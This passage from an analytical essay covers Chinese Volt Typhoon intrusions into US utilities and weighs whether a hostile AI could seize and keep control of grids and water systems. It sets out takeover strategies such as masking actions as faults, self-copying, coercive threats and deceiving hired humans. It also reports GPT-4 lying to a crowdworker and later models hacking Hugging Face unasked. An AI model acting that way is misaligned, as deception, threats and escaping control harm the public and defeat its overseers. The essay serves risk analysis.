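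Haugh also said that the intruders lie dormant and don't spend time collecting intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the data they took from Littleton. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) quotes Michael Horka, a researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, who sees "a combination of the two", preparation and spying. That seems the better reading, because a plan of the grid is useful for both.

China denies involvement. A Wall Street Journal report, excerpted on the blog Law in Action, says that Chinese officials indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a secret meeting in December 2024 and linked them to US support for Taiwan. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the remarks were ambiguous, though most of the Americans present reportedly took them as an admission.

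### Declared beaten, then found again

In July 2025, Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency said that the group had wanted to stay quietly in American networks for a very long time and had "really failed". The Record's *NSA*, a report on the conference where she spoke, also quotes an FBI official as saying that publicity had forced the hackers to abandon their old methods.

Seven months later, Rob Lee of Dragos said the group was still getting into US utilities and that there were compromised sites "we will never find". In The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, he said that several of the largest electricity companies could find and remove the group but that water utilities probably never would. Lee has a commercial interest in this claim because his company sells the monitoring that water utilities lack, but the Littleton case supports him,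 since Littleton learned of its intruders only through a phone call. Dragos also found that during 2025 the group had moved closer to the equipment and was taking data from sensors. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* reported that CISA and its foreign partners still considered the group a threat.

The most recent findings come from Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026), published on 28 October. Over three years, Lumen's researchers notified hundreds of victims, including water and energy companies. The victims were most often in Hawaii, California and Texas. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the campaign also affected Energy Department facilities.

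Volt Typhoon now reaches each target through a chain of hijacked devices, often leaves within hours, erases its traces and returns later by a different route. It can build a new chain in under two minutes, so the authorities have no single network to take down (Kapko, 2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*). Lumen first saw this method in November 2023, so the group had been using it for about twenty months when Walter said the group had failed. Walter may have been right about the older method of staying inside a target's network.

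Short visits are hard to catch. Lumen found that sessions averaged about four hours. If an intruder visits a utility once a month for that long, a check at a random moment has a chance of

4 ÷ 720 ≈ 0.006

of finding anyone there, or about one in 180. Good records of past connections would improve the odds, but many small utilities don't keep them. The method has a cost for the intruder too, because each return depends on some weakness still being open.

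### Why access lasts longer than control

Staff have no reason to look for an intruder until the intruder changes something. Stopping a pump or opening a breaker alerts them within minutes and usually shows them where to start looking.

| Case | Access before any effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Some Volt Typhoon victims | At least five years | No known effect |
| Littleton, 2023 | Up to 289 days | No effect before officials found the intruders |
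| Western Ukraine, 2015 | More than six months | Intruders operated breakers for about an hour at one company, and power was back within six hours |
| Kyivstar, 2023 | About seven months | The telephone network stopped and was fully back after eight days |
| Lviv, 2024 | Nine months | Heating stopped for up to two days |
| Smaller Polish heating plant, 2025 | At least a week | Controllers stopped, and staff began restoring them within about half an hour |

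The pattern is partly the attackers' choice, since most of them did what they came to do and left. Natanz is a partial exception, where the makers of Stuxnet kept command for months because managers blamed human error. An AI could perhaps keep command in the same way, but only while staff mistook its actions for ordinary faults. Using the equipment openly or making demands would give it away.

Only the 2015 attack in Ukraine clearly amounts to seizure, and it lasted about an hour at the company with the best records. The intruders who changed passwords in Minnesota and Poland locked the operators out but don't seem to have kept running the equipment themselves. At the Norwegian dam, the valve stayed open for four hours, but the staff apparently didn't notice for most of that time. No intruder is publicly known to have held a service for even one day against people trying to recover it. This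 is weaker evidence than it sounds that control is hard to keep, because hardly any intruder has tried.

The closest thing to a long contest was over a network of hijacked household and office devices built by Flax Typhoon, another Chinese group. The FBI took over the servers that controlled the network. The hackers attacked the FBI's servers and got the devices back, and the two sides fought over them for a weekend. When the hackers learned their opponent was the FBI, they gave up and destroyed their own servers. Neither side could physically unplug the devices, whereas a utility can send someone to the pump. But an AI acting on its own might not give up when it learned it was facing the FBI.

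### The case that an AI could not hold on

People can disconnect a site or switch off its power, and an AI on the network cannot stop a technician from opening a cabinet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalise this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning what it can change in the world, and argue that people can limit its power with fairly ordinary engineering, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and circuit breakers. For example, if a system has no control over a valve, even a very capable AI that breaks into it cannot use it to open the valve.

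The equipment also needs people to maintain it, because trees fall on power lines, filters clog and pump seals wear out. If an AI drove off the maintenance crews, the grid it controlled would get worse with every storm.

RAND's study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, treats these as requirements. It examined whether an AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. The researchers could not describe a scenario in which it certainly would, but they didn't rule one out. They concluded that to succeed, an AI would have to adopt extinction as an aim, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and survive without human maintainers. Vermeer presented the argument to a general audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really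 Kill Off Humans?* The Sociable's summary of the study stresses that an AI could still cause great devastation if people gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

Causing human extinction is much harder than holding a power grid, so the study can't settle whether an AI could keep control of one. An AI that wanted to keep a grid could leave the line workers alive and at work. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these risks, made a similar argument in reply to RAND, saying that an AI in control could order people to act for it and would be in no hurry. But this assumes the AI could keep control, which the sceptics deny. Governments rely on local police and courts to enforce their orders, and an AI with only a network connection would first need people willing to do the same for it.

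### The AI's own time margin

AI models run in data centres, which need electricity every second and cooling almost as urgently. Most have batteries and diesel generators. Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts and its generators burn a quarter of a litre of diesel for each kilowatt-hour. It then needs

100,000 × 0.25 = 25,000 litres an hour,

so a tanker carrying 30,000 litres has to arrive every 72 minutes. Fuel for two days is a lot to store on site, and after that the AI depends on refineries, roads and drivers. A data centre with its own gas turbines depends on a pipeline instead. Many also use large amounts of water for cooling.

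The chips would last longer, so fuel and electricity are the more urgent need. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or roughly every three hours, mostly because of hardware problems. But software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and only three required substantial work by staff. If 9 per cent of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about three quarters would still work after three years.

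This gives a hostile AI a reason to keep the power on wherever it runs. A threat to black out its own region would be hard to believe, but the same threat against another continent might be credible.

An AI might keep control by copying itself. A single copy of a large model needs far less than a whole data centre, and copies could run in many countries at once. To stop all of them, people might have to cut power or communications very widely and do much of the damage themselves. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) considers measures as drastic as shutting down the global internet, and finds them difficult to carry out and likely to cause great harm. Switching off a widely copied AI could therefore be very hard, but staff could still take a waterworks back from it just by disconnecting the waterworks.

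### Threats, and too many failures at once

An AI might not need lasting control if it could frighten people into doing what it wanted. States already think about hacking this way. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China built its hacking apparatus partly to gain leverage in peacetime. Senator Mike Rounds told CBS News that he thinks China wants to be able to say "Don't mess with us" when the time comes.

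Hidden access suits this purpose because nobody can easily prove that it is gone. Suppose an intruder demonstrates control at one utility and claims to be inside 200. If a search takes a month and there are enough experts to work on ten utilities at a time, it takes

200 ÷ 10 = 20 months

to check them all. The threat would outlast the intruder's control of the first utility by more than a year, and it might work even if most of the claim was a bluff. Colonial Pipeline shut itself down in 2021 because it was unsure about its controls.

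A utility that can run by hand, however, can disconnect first and look for the intruder later. A government that gives in also leaves the access in place for the next demand. The threat is therefore strongest against services with no manual fallback and a short time margin, such as a telephone network.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes a world so automated that it could not recover if many systems failed together. He expects such a catastrophe to begin when society is already under strain, for example during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Crews would then have more sites to visit than they could manage. His argument assumes far more automation than most utilities have today, and smaller failures along the way would give people a chance to restore some manual control. They might not take it, since little changed between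 the attack on Aliquippa's water system in 2023 and the one on Braham's in 2026.

### Hired hands and robots

An AI without a body could also get people to do physical tasks for it. In his essay on AI takeover, Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats or a promise of good treatment once the AIs were in charge. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that an AI with internet access could earn or steal money and pay people to do physical work. The people it paid would not have to know that they were working for an AI.

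OpenAI's GPT-4 set a small precedent in tests before its release in 2023, when it got a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers had set up the test and helped GPT-4, but today's models would need much less help.

Criminals regularly pay someone to plug in a device or ignore a security breach, and an AI probably could too, since this takes only one person for one afternoon. To hold a power station, it would need a crew to stay for months, with the police outside and the owner refusing to pay their wages. Money and deception seem too weak for that. It is more plausible that people would help because they believed in the AI. If a large part of the public, or a government, came to think that the AI ran the grid better than its opponents would, the people with physical access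 to the equipment would be on its side. The dispute would then be political, and its opponents could not settle it just by being able to disconnect a pump.

Robots might eventually replace the crews. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expect AI to direct human workers at first and fully automated robot factories to follow. If a country's utilities needed 500,000 field workers and it had 10,000 robots that could do the job, doubling the number of robots every year would take nearly six years to fill the need. Faster doubling would shorten this, but for most of that time the factories, mines and power stations supporting the robots would still depend on people. Owners could also switch off robots on a network, unless the AI controlled those switches as well.

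### Control that people hand over

The best-known takeover scenario avoids most of these obstacles. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, the AI gains control without seizing the grid. Governments and companies trust it, give it growing authority and help it build a robot workforce. It turns on people only when it no longer needs them, which is consistent with the sceptics' point about maintenance.

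Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario's leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. In his view, other people would also have advanced AI and would use it to protect their computers and their health. This is a good objection to the idea of a sudden attack, but it is weaker if the defenders' own AI systems share the leading AI's hidden aims, or if nobody thinks there is anything to defend against.

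*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a loss of human control that doesn't require a hostile AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want, and each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. A water company could similarly lose, over time, the staff and software it would need to run its pumps without AI. One reply is that owners and voters could use obedient AI to look after their interests, and would notice if the water supply stopped serving them, although noticing would help only if someone could still fix the problem.

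The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts published in February, judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control in a lasting way, though they were improving. It also noted that experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face without being asked to, and newer ones have defeated AISI's secured network. The part of the judgement that rested on weak hacking skills is now much less convincing. The dependence on technicians, fuel deliveries and spare parts has changed much less, and it will last until employers decide to automate those jobs.
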